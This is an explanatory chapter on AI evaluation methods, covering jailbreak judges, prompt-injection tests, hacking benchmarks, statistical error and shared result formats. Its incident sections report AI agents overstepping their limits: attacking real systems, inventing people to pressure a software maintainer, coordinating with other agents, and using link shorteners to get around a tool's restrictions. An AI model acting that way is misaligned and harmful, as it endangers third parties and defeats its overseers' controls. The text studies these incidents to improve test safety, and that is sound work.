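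Using one judge for every model doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models that both have a true rate of 50%, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. The reported rates are 46% and 60%. The figures imply error rates like these:

| | Successes caught | Failures wrongly flagged | Reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| Model B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

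Something similar has happened in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe responses as harmful, an error that was rare with other models. They also cite evidence that some attacks make a model produce nonsense, which judges count as a successful attack. They recommend publishing the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each attack.

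Even with an accurate judge, results can be misleading if the test includes requests that are not harmful. The 160 "harmful" requests included a question about using adult dating apps successfully. Of ten requests meant to violate OpenAI's rules on political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation, seven borderline and two harmless. The study that wrote these requests had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a failure of OpenAI's policy, but many of the responses it counted may have been ordinary help.

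Researchers must still decide what counts as harm, but a shared library can record enough detail for others to find problems with their measurements. Chouldechova and colleagues report that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the published code. They had to run new experiments because the existing logs lacked the detail for a reanalysis. A useful log of an attack test contains every attempt, the full reply and the judge's verdict, as well as the final rate.

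### Prompt injection

In April 2024 Meta released *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), one of the first broad collections of security tests. It covers both attacks on models and attacks by them, testing whether a model writes insecure code, helps with cyberattacks, is vulnerable to prompt injection, misuses a program that runs its code, and exploits flaws in software. The code is public, so other groups can run the tests on new models.

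In each prompt-injection test, a system prompt sets a rule, such as keeping a password secret, and the user's input is designed to get round it. A judge model then answers a narrow question about the reply, such as whether it contains the password.

The narrow question leaves the judge less room for error than "Is this reply harmful?", but the judge can still miss a leaked password. Some of the 15 attack techniques disguise text in a code, and a reply that gave away the password in code would not contain the word itself.

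The tests separate attacks that only break the application's rules from those that would also do obvious harm. A tutoring program that starts discussing football has failed to follow instructions, but nobody is in danger. A single success rate for both kinds of attack would hide this difference.

Every model that Bhatt and colleagues tested failed at least 26% of the injection tests, and the worst failed 41%. The average was 28%, so most models must have been near the bottom of the range. The models also complied with 13% to 47% of requests to misuse the program that ran their code. These results are for models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 and are now mainly of historical interest.

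They also probably underestimated what a determined attacker could have done at the time, because Bhatt and colleagues left out attacks that unfold over several messages and attacks that a program refines automatically. The most worrying injections for current agents often arrive in a web page or a file instead of the user's message. A model that does well on short password tests may still follow an instruction buried in a long document, so test items for an agent need to resemble its real work.

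A model could get a perfect score on most such tests by refusing everything. To detect this, Bhatt and colleagues introduced the false refusal rate, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. Their harmless requests sound suspicious but have legitimate uses, especially in defending computer systems. Many models answered most of these while refusing most requests for help with attacks. An attack success rate is much more informative alongside the false refusal rate, because a buyer can then tell whether a model distinguishes dangerous requests from harmless ones or refuses both.

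### Hacking ability

To measure whether models could exploit software, Bhatt and colleagues generated programs of about 100 lines, each with a deliberate flaw and a known solution. Most models in 2024 did not fully solve the tests, although those better at coding scored higher. The researchers concluded that models needed further work to become proficient.

Two years later, models could complete much harder tests. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a model that Anthropic had announced in April. The institute uses capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent must break into a system and retrieve hidden data. No model could complete its expert-level challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them.

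AISI also uses a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attack on it has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The average number of steps is useful for comparing models that would all score zero on complete attacks. The success rate of 3 in 10 is more relevant to risk, but ten attempts give only a rough estimate, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. An attacker may not need a high rate, because at 30% per attempt, three independent attempts would succeed at least once about 66% of the time, provided that nobody noticed the failures and fixed the weakness.

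AISI's 73% and the 81% that Moonshot reported for Kimi K3.1 Pro come from different tasks, so readers can't use them to decide which model is better at hacking. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 was more useful for this because the institutes that ran it could compare Kimi K3 with other models they had tested.

### The July 2026 AISI incident

A sandbox with an open internet connection doesn't protect real systems outside it from a hacking test.

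AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test that ran one hacking challenge 122 times to compare a new simulated network with an old one. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the task:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
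|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI noticed it only on 28 July, when its general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour.

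The agents used the connection that AISI had given them and never broke out of the sandbox. Earlier models had not abused the connection in this way. AISI acknowledges that it was too slow to reconsider the risk as models improved.

Some runs also had a faulty prompt that made the task seem to have no permitted solution. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules. However, this can't be the whole explanation, because agents also broke rules in some runs where they had everything they needed.

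The table is not a precise comparison of the two models, because open internet access compromised the measurement as well as safety. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge and explaining how to use accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used them, so the runs were not independent, and one agent's behaviour may have raised the count for others.

Choosing a different model wouldn't solve the problem either. When Järviniemi and colleagues simulated the situation, the failures were most prominent in Mythos 5, but models from other companies behaved similarly. AISI (2026) sensibly concludes that the environment has to prevent harm however the model behaves.

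AISI is now adding detailed network controls, monitoring that can block actions during a test, and checks that each task has a legitimate solution. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in the institute's hacking tests. This is a clear improvement in safety, but an agent that can't look up documentation or download a tool may score lower, so evaluators should be careful about comparing new results with those from before July.

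### Anthropic's October report

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers less severe behaviour in a wider range of settings. It describes four kinds of action by Claude:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- getting round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
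- using link-shortening services to evade the limits of its tool for fetching web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal impact. It has not named the organisations, both at their request and to avoid exposing their weaknesses, so outsiders can do little to check this claim.

The link-shortening case shows that a limit inside a tool controls only the requests the tool recognises, so an agent may find another route to the same page. A network-level block is harder to evade. Filling in a form is a different problem because it looks like normal use of a website. The surest protection is to have the agent work on a copy of the site.

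*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic chose a blunter solution and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. This addresses the incidents that happened in tests, but not those that happened during ordinary work inside the company, where an agent often needs the web.

The break-ins during Anthropic's earlier hacking tests came from a misconfiguration. There was no decision about internet access to review, so a stricter policy alone would not have helped. An evaluator can guard against this mistake by trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the first run and stopping if the attempt succeeds.

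Monitoring is a second line of defence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it blocks that action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI had no such system monitoring its runs in July, and one might have saved it three days. But the classifier can make mistakes, and each false alarm ends a run early. The evaluator then has to decide whether to count that run as a failure, repeat it or leave it out, and should record the choice because it can change the score.

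### Open and secret attack sets

Publishing a set of attacks lets other people check it. Because the earlier study's requests were public, Chouldechova and colleagues could show that many of the "harmful" ones were harmless. They could also repeat the experiment on Llama 2 because the 100 requests were public. If both sets had been secret, the misleading success rates would probably have gone unchallenged.

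As with other public benchmarks, developers can train models on the published items. Bhatt and colleagues wrote their attack tests partly for this purpose, so that developers could measure a weakness, train the model to resist it and measure again. Such training may make the model safer, but the same attacks are then a poor test of how it will handle new ones, because it may have learned to refuse only the attacks it was trained on.

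How much this inflates security scores is uncertain. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) notes that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game, and the history of SWE-bench Verified shows that exposure can make a public benchmark less reliable. Attack sets may be affected more than ordinary benchmarks because developers have a legitimate reason to train on them, which is to fix known weaknesses.

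An evaluator can estimate the effect by writing two sets of attacks in the same way, publishing one and keeping the other private. Suppose the public attacks succeed against a new model 5% of the time and the private ones 20%. Most of the model's apparent resistance may then be specific to the published attacks. To check whether the private attacks are just harder, the evaluator can run both sets on a model trained before either existed. If both sets succeed at similar rates against the older model, the gap in the new model is good evidence of training to the test.

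Generated items suit some security tests, such as the exploit tests in CyberSecEval 2, which use randomly generated programs. They work less well for jailbreaks and prompt injections, where the skill is in finding a new kind of attack, because a generator mostly produces variations on old ones.

Keeping attacks secret is easier to justify than keeping mathematics problems secret, because criminals can use a working jailbreak until developers fix it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the scoring code, the judge's error rates and a sample of harmless or outdated attacks immediately, and to release the rest after developers have had time to respond. Until then, an independent group with access to the full set could check whether the requests are harmful and whether the judge scores them correctly.

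## Repeating the evaluation and estimating the error

Running the same evaluation twice usually gives two different scores, even if nobody changes the model, the questions or the code. A gap between two models means little until the evaluator knows how large a gap could appear without any real difference between them. The variation has three sources:

| Source | What changes | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
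| Items | The benchmark could have contained other questions of the same kind | More items |
| Runs | The model answers the same question differently next time | More runs |
| Set-ups | Another group uses a different prompt, token limit, parser or software version | Matching the set-ups |

Evaluators usually express the error as a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true value 95% of the time. When they calculate it from the right and wrong answers in one run, it reflects the combined variation from items and runs, but not variation from the set-up. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a warning from NIST's draft guide to benchmark evaluations that the analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format or an agent's environment.

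### The error of one score

If a model has accuracy p on a benchmark of n items, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

For an accuracy of 77% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions, the standard error is √(0.77 × 0.23 ÷ 198), or 3.0 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors each way, so the result is 77% ± 5.9 points. Halving the standard error would take four times as many questions.

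The interval runs from about 71% to 83%, which easily contains the 74% to 80% that Epoch AI got from gpt-oss with different prompts and temperatures. However, this comparison overstates the role of chance a little, because Epoch AI asked the same 198 questions every time, so chance differences between runs could come only from randomness in the answers. If about half of the variance came from that randomness, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 3.0 points. A gap of 6 points between the best and worst of several settings would then be unsurprising. Epoch AI's repeat runs with unchanged settings, which varied about as much, are better evidence than either calculation.

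### Two models on the same items

Two models that take the same test tend to find the same questions hard. An evaluator who compares them question by question can remove much of the error that comes from the choice of questions. Here are invented results for two models on GPQA Diamond:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 133 | 20 |
| A wrong | 10 | 35 |

Model A scores 77.3% and model B 72.2%, a difference of 5.1 points. The 168 questions on which they agree contribute nothing to that difference. If A alone is right on b questions and B alone on c, the paired standard error is

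√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

With b = 20 and c = 10, the paired standard error is 2.7 points. With only the two totals, one would have to combine the models' separate standard errors (3.0 and 3.2 points), which gives 4.4. The paired interval for A's lead runs from −0.3 to 10.4 points, and the unpaired one from −3.5 to 13.6. Even in the paired analysis, A's 5-point lead on GPQA Diamond falls just short of the usual standard for significance.

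Pairing helps because the models agree on most questions. If only A had been right on 45 questions and only B on 35, their totals could have been the same, but the paired error would have been 4.5 points and pairing would not have reduced the error.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, tested this on more than 100,000 pairs of real models. For models of similar accuracy, the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. In the invented example, these are 2.7 and 3.0 points. Readers who have only the published totals can therefore use the standard error of one score as a rough estimate of the paired one. By this rule, Claude Opus 5's lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro on SWE-bench Verified, 97.0% to 96.4%, has a standard error of roughly 0.8 points, so it is weak evidence that Claude is better. Wang's data come only from tests of correctness,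 so the rule may not hold for other kinds of evaluation.

### How much repeated runs help

Wang splits the variance of a score into two parts. Data variance comes from differences in difficulty between questions, and prediction variance from a model's changing answers to the same question. With k runs of each of n questions, the standard error is

√((data variance + prediction variance ÷ k) ÷ n)

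More runs shrink only the second term. Wang found that prediction variance is usually the larger part when the evaluator compares two models question by question, so averaging several runs can pay off handsomely. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang gives these approximate figures for two typical models near 50% accuracy:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
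|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one run | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged over runs | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one run | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged over runs | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Lowering the temperature makes a model's answers more consistent, but it doesn't necessarily make the score a more precise estimate of the model's ability. In Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise at 0.2, but the total noise was about the same.

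Wang also warns against estimating the noise from the spread of a few total scores. In a simulation with 100 questions and five runs, the estimate from the five totals had about 500 times the variance of the estimate from the individual answers. Both methods use the same data, so an evaluator who has saved the individual answers can get the better estimate without collecting more data.

Agents' scores vary a lot between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks from three models in two scaffolds. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Even at a temperature of 0, the standard deviation was above 1.5 points. They conclude that published improvements of 2 or 3 points may be noise.

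*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) calculates that detecting a 2-point gain takes about 9 runs, and detecting a 1-point gain takes about 36. Halving the gain quadruples the number of runs needed, just as it quadruples the number of questions needed. Few groups will pay to confirm a 1-point gain, because 36 runs of 500 tasks make 18,000 attempts, which would cost about $23,000 at the $1.29 per task that Vals AI reported for Claude Opus 5.

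A judge model can add its own randomness. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) ran one configuration of LiveMCPBench, a set of 95 tasks for agents that use tools, 23 times. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. A developer who published only the best run would report a score about 7 points above the mean. The scores vary partly because the judge writes new grading criteria for each task in every run, so the same work can pass in one run and fail in another.

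If random variation affected each task independently, the standard deviation between these runs would be at most 4.7 points. The observed 5.4 could be due to chance, but it could also be due to a service fault that spoils many tasks in the same run. When scores vary more than the formula allows, it is worth checking for such a fault before paying for more runs.

Further runs eventually stop being useful. In *International Joint Testing Exercise*, Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had two models attempt hacking challenges ten times each. The uncertainty fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, perhaps because the remaining uncertainty came mostly from the choice of tasks. Results on individual tasks were still erratic. On the Intercode benchmark, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not others, and the other model did so on 39.

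Consistency matters to users, and an average score doesn't show it. Suppose one agent always solves the same 70% of tasks, while another has a 70% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 70%, but over five attempts the first agent solves 70% of tasks every time, while the second solves only 17% on all five attempts and 99.8% at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues recommend reporting both shares alongside the average. A company that wants to automate a task completely should care most about the share solved on every attempt, since nobody will be there to pick the best of the five.

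Researchers at Princeton University tested 14 leading models, giving each five attempts per task. Accuracy rose steadily across models released between early 2024 and late 2025, but a combined measure of the models' consistency, robustness and ability to predict their own failures improved only slightly.

### Benchmark accuracy and generalised accuracy

Whether the choice of questions counts as error at all depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a NIST report also known as AI 800-3, distinguish two quantities:

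- Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the fixed set of questions in the benchmark.
- Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on all the questions similar to those in the benchmark.

An evaluation can measure how well a model answers a particular set of questions or how well it understands the wider subject. Wang's example of the first is a driving theory test with published questions, where passing means knowing those particular answers. Most people who quote a GPQA score care about the model's grasp of science, not its answers to 198 specific questions.

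The table shows how the 95% interval for a GPQA Diamond score of 77% changes with the number of runs, assuming again that half of the variance comes from the runs:

| Runs | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ± 4.1 points | ± 5.9 points |
| 4 | ± 2.1 points | ± 4.6 points |
| 8 | ± 1.5 points | ± 4.4 points |
| 32 | ± 0.7 points | ± 4.2 points |

After 32 runs, an evaluator can estimate a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions (benchmark accuracy) almost exactly, but can estimate its accuracy on other questions (generalised accuracy) little better than after 4 runs. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. NIST's *New Report*, an overview of the work, notes that the standard-error formula gives valid confidence intervals for generalised accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

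An interval based only on the variation between runs can make a result look too certain. Wang criticises the designers of Terminal-Bench for using such intervals. The benchmark has fewer than 100 tasks, so the choice of tasks could easily matter more than the intervals suggest.

Generalised accuracy also assumes that the questions are a random sample from a larger collection. Experts wrote GPQA's questions and the designers selected them, so they are not a random sample. The interval is still a reasonable guide to how the model would do on more questions written and selected in the same way, but it does not show how the model would do in a laboratory.

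### What mixed models add

Keller and colleagues recommend that evaluators consider generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences and rare in AI evaluation. (These are statistical models, not language models.) In a simple version, the chance that a language model answers a question correctly depends on its ability and the question's difficulty:

log(chance of success ÷ chance of failure) = ability − difficulty

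The analysis estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty from all the models' answers, and treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution. Keller and colleagues tried the approach on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (a short multilingual version of MMLU). When the statistical model suited the data, its estimates of generalised accuracy were similar to simple averages but had narrower intervals.

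The extra precision depends on additional assumptions. If the real difficulties don't follow the assumed distribution, the interval may be too narrow. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, which most published scores don't allow.

For many evaluators, the difficulty estimates may be more useful than the narrower intervals. On GPQA Diamond, the chemistry questions were particularly hard for the 22 models. The question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. Either different questions are hard for people and for models, or the labels are poor. The estimates can also help evaluators find faulty questions.

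The method also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged about 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading small tables and the other about spotting invalid arguments. On the table task, they were more consistent on each question but their scores varied more between questions, which the averages alone don't show. An evaluator with money for more testing should probably write more questions about tables and run the existing questions about arguments more often.

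Most evaluation libraries offer much less. Of the 57 that Zhao and colleagues studied, only 13 (22.8%) quantify the uncertainty in a score, and five (8.8%) alert users when a score gets worse between runs. This is a poor record, given that the basic formula takes one line of code and the library already logs every answer.

### Rerunning HELM's published tests

No formula can predict the result when another group repeats a test on its own machines. Batzner and colleagues reran fourteen of HELM's benchmarks on three small models from 2023 (Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B) and compared the results with HELM's official records. They converted both to a common format, matched items by the text of the prompt and the reference answer, and counted how often the two scores for an item agreed.

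The matching worked for 39 of the 42 combinations of model and benchmark. The three failures all involved Entity Matching, which asks whether two product listings describe the same thing. The official and new runs each contained 1,000 examples with the same identifiers, but the examples themselves were all different. HELM uses a fixed random seed to pick examples from a table. A change in pandas, a Python library for handling tables, had altered the order of the rows, so HELM picked different examples with the same seed. With software from the time of the original test, HELM selected the official examples again.

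A confidence interval for generalised accuracy does cover this particular accident, since both sets are samples from one larger collection, but it does not protect paired comparisons. Anyone who tested a new model today and used the identifiers to match its answers with the official results would be comparing answers to different questions.

The largest disagreement among the other 39 came from Pythia on a test of reasoning in ordinary language. HELM's settings made the software end each reply at the first line break. In the official run, Pythia's replies began with a line break, so the software left them empty and scored them zero. The new run produced text and scored low, but above zero. The official run had apparently used an outside provider, while Batzner and colleagues ran the model themselves. The official score was faulty in this case, so matching it would have meant repeating the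 error.

On WikiFact, a test of factual knowledge, the scores agreed for 92.0% to 92.7% of items, depending on the model. The test uses a temperature of 1.0, so some disagreement is inevitable. If an item has a chance p of success in each run, two runs agree on it with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

A model with a 4% chance of answering each question correctly would get the same result on two runs about 92% of the time, mostly by failing both times. The WikiFact figure is therefore consistent with chance, but it isn't strong evidence of careful reproduction. The same figure would be more worrying on a test run at a temperature of 0.

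Some smaller disagreements remained, mostly for Pythia, and Batzner and colleagues couldn't determine whether the model files, the numerical precision or the software caused them. Their audit shows that using the same library, recipe and seed doesn't guarantee the same test, because the versions of the underlying software also matter. It doesn't establish how far HELM's overall scores would move, since errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

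### Re-scoring other people's models

Researchers who build a new model often retest competing models, and careful teams compare their results with the published ones. Xue, Rout and colleagues (2026) did this in *dQwen3.5*, using one fixed procedure for four diffusion language models, which fill in the gaps in a masked text instead of writing from left to right. Across 18 published results, the median difference was about two points, but two results on programming tests differed by about 13 points.

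Four of the 18 show why the same gap can mean different things:

| Model and benchmark | Published | Re-scored | Items in the new test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream-7B, MMLU | 69.5% | 71.5% | 14,042 |
| LLaDA-8B, HumanEval | 35.4% | 33.5% | 164 |
| Dream-7B, HumanEval | 57.9% | 44.5% | 164 |
| Dream-Coder-7B, MBPP | 75.9% | 62.4% | 500 |

LLaDA's gap on HumanEval is three problems, which chance could easily explain. Dream's gap on MMLU is about the same size in percentage points, but it amounts to more than 270 questions, or about five standard errors. Something in the set-up must have differed, even though most readers would call a 2-point gap a successful reproduction.

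The large gaps have identifiable causes. Dream's developers let the model answer with some randomness and cleaned up the code it wrote with a separate program before grading. Dream-Coder's developers used a version of MBPP with 378 problems, while Xue and colleagues used 500 and added three worked examples to the prompt.

Small formatting details can also affect scores. When Xue and colleagues replaced MBPP's usual markers around the code with ordinary code-block marks, the score of one of their own small models rose from 23.2% to 29.4%.

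Twelve of the re-scored results were lower than the published ones, five were higher and one was the same. This could be chance. It could also mean that developers chose settings that favoured their models or that the common procedure suited some models badly, as with HELM's lower MMLU scores for closed models.

### When several groups test one model

The most direct way to test a shared library is to have several groups run it on the same model and compare their scores. Government institutes did something close to this in late 2024. International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), a report from the body later renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes a trial by American, British and Singaporean teams. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used two platforms, Inspect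 and Moonshot (a testing tool unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI).

All three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Their scores still differed by more than 5 points. After sharing code and reading each other's logs, they traced the problem to the token limit and the way the software extracted answers, and Singapore's score changed:

| Team | First score | Final score |
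|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| United Kingdom | | 94.8% ± 0.6 |
| United States | | 96.4% ± 0.5 |

The margins match the formula's standard errors for GSM8K's 1,319 problems. Singapore's first score was more than ten standard errors below the American one. An interval around Singapore's score would have been narrow and would have excluded the other teams' results.

The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, and their scores differed by 0.2 points. The British team's score was 1.6 points lower than the American team's, about twice the standard error of the difference. The British team's use of different examples may explain part of that gap, though the trial didn't test this.

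On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately wrote different prompts. Their scores were 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 out of 100. The American team, which scored highest, asked the model to reason step by step and spent extra time tuning the prompt.

The hacking tests in Seah and colleagues' report started from a common baseline. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, teams from Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office used a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and then each team varied different settings. Changing the agent's prompt or removing a single tool had no significant effect on the success rate, but a higher temperature worsened the performance of one of the two models. The full report and the summary differ on which model it was, and outsiders can't rerun the test to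 find out because the models' names are secret.

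## Publishing results that other groups can compare

Most readers who compare two published scores can't rerun either test, so they depend on what the evaluators wrote down. Shared libraries have standardised these records less than the tests themselves.

### Why shared code leaves different records

Each library saves results in its own format, and Batzner and colleagues describe three of these formats. HELM spreads a run over up to five files, with the settings in one, the prompts and replies in another and the average scores in a third. The LM Evaluation Harness puts the scores and settings for all its tasks in one file, and saves individual answers separately if the user asks for them. Inspect keeps everything in a single log, including the solver's steps. Anyone who wants to combine results from all three has to write a separate program to read each format.

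Results in papers are even harder to combine, because programs can't easily read them and each paper lays them out differently. Many papers also omit settings such as the temperature.

### The five blocks of Every Eval Ever

In June 2026 Batzner and colleagues published Every Eval Ever, a common format for results from any library, leaderboard or paper, along with a public collection of results. About 40 researchers gave structured feedback on the design, and about 110 commented informally. A field got its own place in the format only if at least one existing library or publication already reported it, most contributors thought readers needed it to interpret or reuse a score, and they expected others to be able to report it in future.

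A record has five blocks:

- The source block identifies who reported the result, whether they developed the model, and whether the result comes from a test run or from a document such as a paper.
- The model block gives the exact model and either the provider or the inference engine that ran it.
- The configuration block holds settings such as the temperature, the token limit and the text that makes the model stop.
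- The results block gives each score with its metric, its uncertainty and whether a higher number is better. A score of 0.31 is poor on a coding test but may be good on a test of toxicity.
- The instance-level block is an optional companion file with the prompt, reply, reference answer and score for every item. For an agent, it also has the tool calls.

Suppose an outside laboratory runs the earlier plant quiz in Inspect on an invented model called Fern-7B, which gets 154 of 200 questions right. A shortened record might look like this:

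```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "plant_quiz/example-lab/fern-7b/1790812800",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1790812800",
  "source_metadata": {
    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": {"name": "inspect_ai", "version": "0.3.226"},
  "model_info": {
    "id": "example-lab/fern-7b",
    "inference_engine": {"name": "vllm", "version": "0.6.0"}
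  },
  "evaluation_results": [{
    "evaluation_name": "plant_quiz",
    "source_data": {"source_type": "other"},
    "metric_config": {"score_type": "continuous",
                      "lower_is_better": false},
    "score_details": {"score": 0.77,
                      "uncertainty": {"standard_error": 0.03}},
    "generation_config": {"generation_args": {"temperature": 0.0}}
  }],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {"format": "jsonl"}
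}
```

The long number is the date, in seconds since the start of 1970. The last line points to the companion file, which also records how the software extracted each item's answer, so a reader can check whether the parser missed correct answers. The file identifies each item by a code computed from the question and the reference answer, so two groups can match their questions even if they numbered them differently. The HELM audit used this kind of matching to discover that one benchmark's examples had changed.

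The example doesn't give the token limit or the prompt template. The format would still accept it because all the generation settings are optional.

### The case for incomplete records

A stricter format would exclude most existing results, because few evaluators published every setting. But a lenient one lets contributors leave out details that determine whether two scores are comparable. Batzner and colleagues compromise by leaving unknown settings visibly missing and never filling in a default.

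Making the settings optional is sensible for old results. If nobody recorded the temperature used in a 2023 test, a guess would be worse than a blank. There is less reason to omit the settings from new results, because the evaluator still has them. A journal or leaderboard could require its contributors to report them without changing the format.

The collection also keeps results that conflict. LLaMA-65B's two MMLU scores from 2023 both belong in it, each with the name of the library that produced it. Maintainers don't decide which of two valid results is right, and they don't edit or delete a record after accepting it. They can add a corrected version that links to the old one, or mark a faulty record as retracted. Readers can therefore still check earlier analyses that used the record.

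The project provides converters for HELM, the Harness and Inspect so that contributors don't have to retype their results. Volunteers have written others for leaderboards such as SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. The Inspect converter can preserve details such as the judge model, its instructions, the agent's tools and the sandbox settings. The HELM converter sometimes has to guess which provider ran the model.

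More worryingly, the Harness converter records a zero and marks the answer wrong when an item has no numeric score. A software fault could then look like a mistake by the model. Leaving the score blank would be safer and would match how the project treats missing settings.

### What the collected records show

By May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results in 31 formats, covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. The model and benchmark counts are probably both too high. The list of the most-tested models has separate entries for "Claude-3.5-Sonnet" and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet", and another for humans. Many of the benchmarks are variations on popular ones, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*.

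Batzner and colleagues measured how often the records contain each kind of information, averaged over the 31 formats:

| Information | Average share of records |
|---|---|
| Model name | 100% |
| Source of the benchmark | 96% |
| Metric | 77% |
| Number of items, for estimating uncertainty | 30% |
| Inference platform (the provider) | 27% |
| Temperature | 23% |
| Token limit | 23% |

These averages give every format equal weight, however many results it contains. If every result counts equally instead, the platform is missing or unknown in 98% of cases. IBM Research reports that developers identify the platform 2% of the time and the temperature less than 25% of the time. These two figures use different averages, so they don't mean that temperature is much better documented. Averaged over formats, developers identify the platform 27% of the time and the temperature 23% of the time.

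Some of the blanks are also legitimate. An evaluator who runs an open model locally has no provider to name and should give the inference engine instead. Temperature has no effect on log-likelihood scoring, so it can be left blank there. The figures therefore overstate how much evaluators have failed to report, though probably not by enough to change the overall conclusion.

Good records could save a lot of money. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the tests would cost about $221,000 with a mid-priced model and $368,000 with an expensive one, including the cost of a judge. They assume 1,000 questions per benchmark and only 20 tokens per answer, excluding the judge's tokens. Reasoning models and agents write far more, so the real cost would be much higher.

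### Evaluation Cards

A reader could miss that a record like Fern-7B's lacks the token limit. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a public website that adds warnings about such gaps to the results in Every Eval Ever. To find out what readers need, they screened 748 papers and extracted 730 recommendations from the 52 that met their criteria. They also interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists (10, according to the abstract).

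The site traces each score through five levels: the family of benchmarks, any composite index that includes the benchmark, the benchmark itself, the subset of questions, and the metric. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced questions of the MATH-500 benchmark, as reported by Artificial Analysis. Another model's score on all of MATH would be from a different test.

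The site then checks four things:

| Check | What the site looks for | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature and token limit; for agents, also the software, plan and limits | Random seeds and hardware |
| Completeness | How many of 28 fields about a benchmark contain information | Whether the information describes a good test |
| Provenance | Whether the developer or an outsider reported the score | Wrong labels, since reporters describe their own relationship |
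| Comparability | Scores for the same model and test that differ by more than 5% | Whether chance explains the difference |

Researchers can see which fields are missing, while other readers get a plain sentence such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

Reuel and colleagues applied the checks to about 102,000 results. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of the settings in the reproducibility check. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside group reported results for the same model and benchmark. The developers' records included none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' records included 16.6% of them on average.

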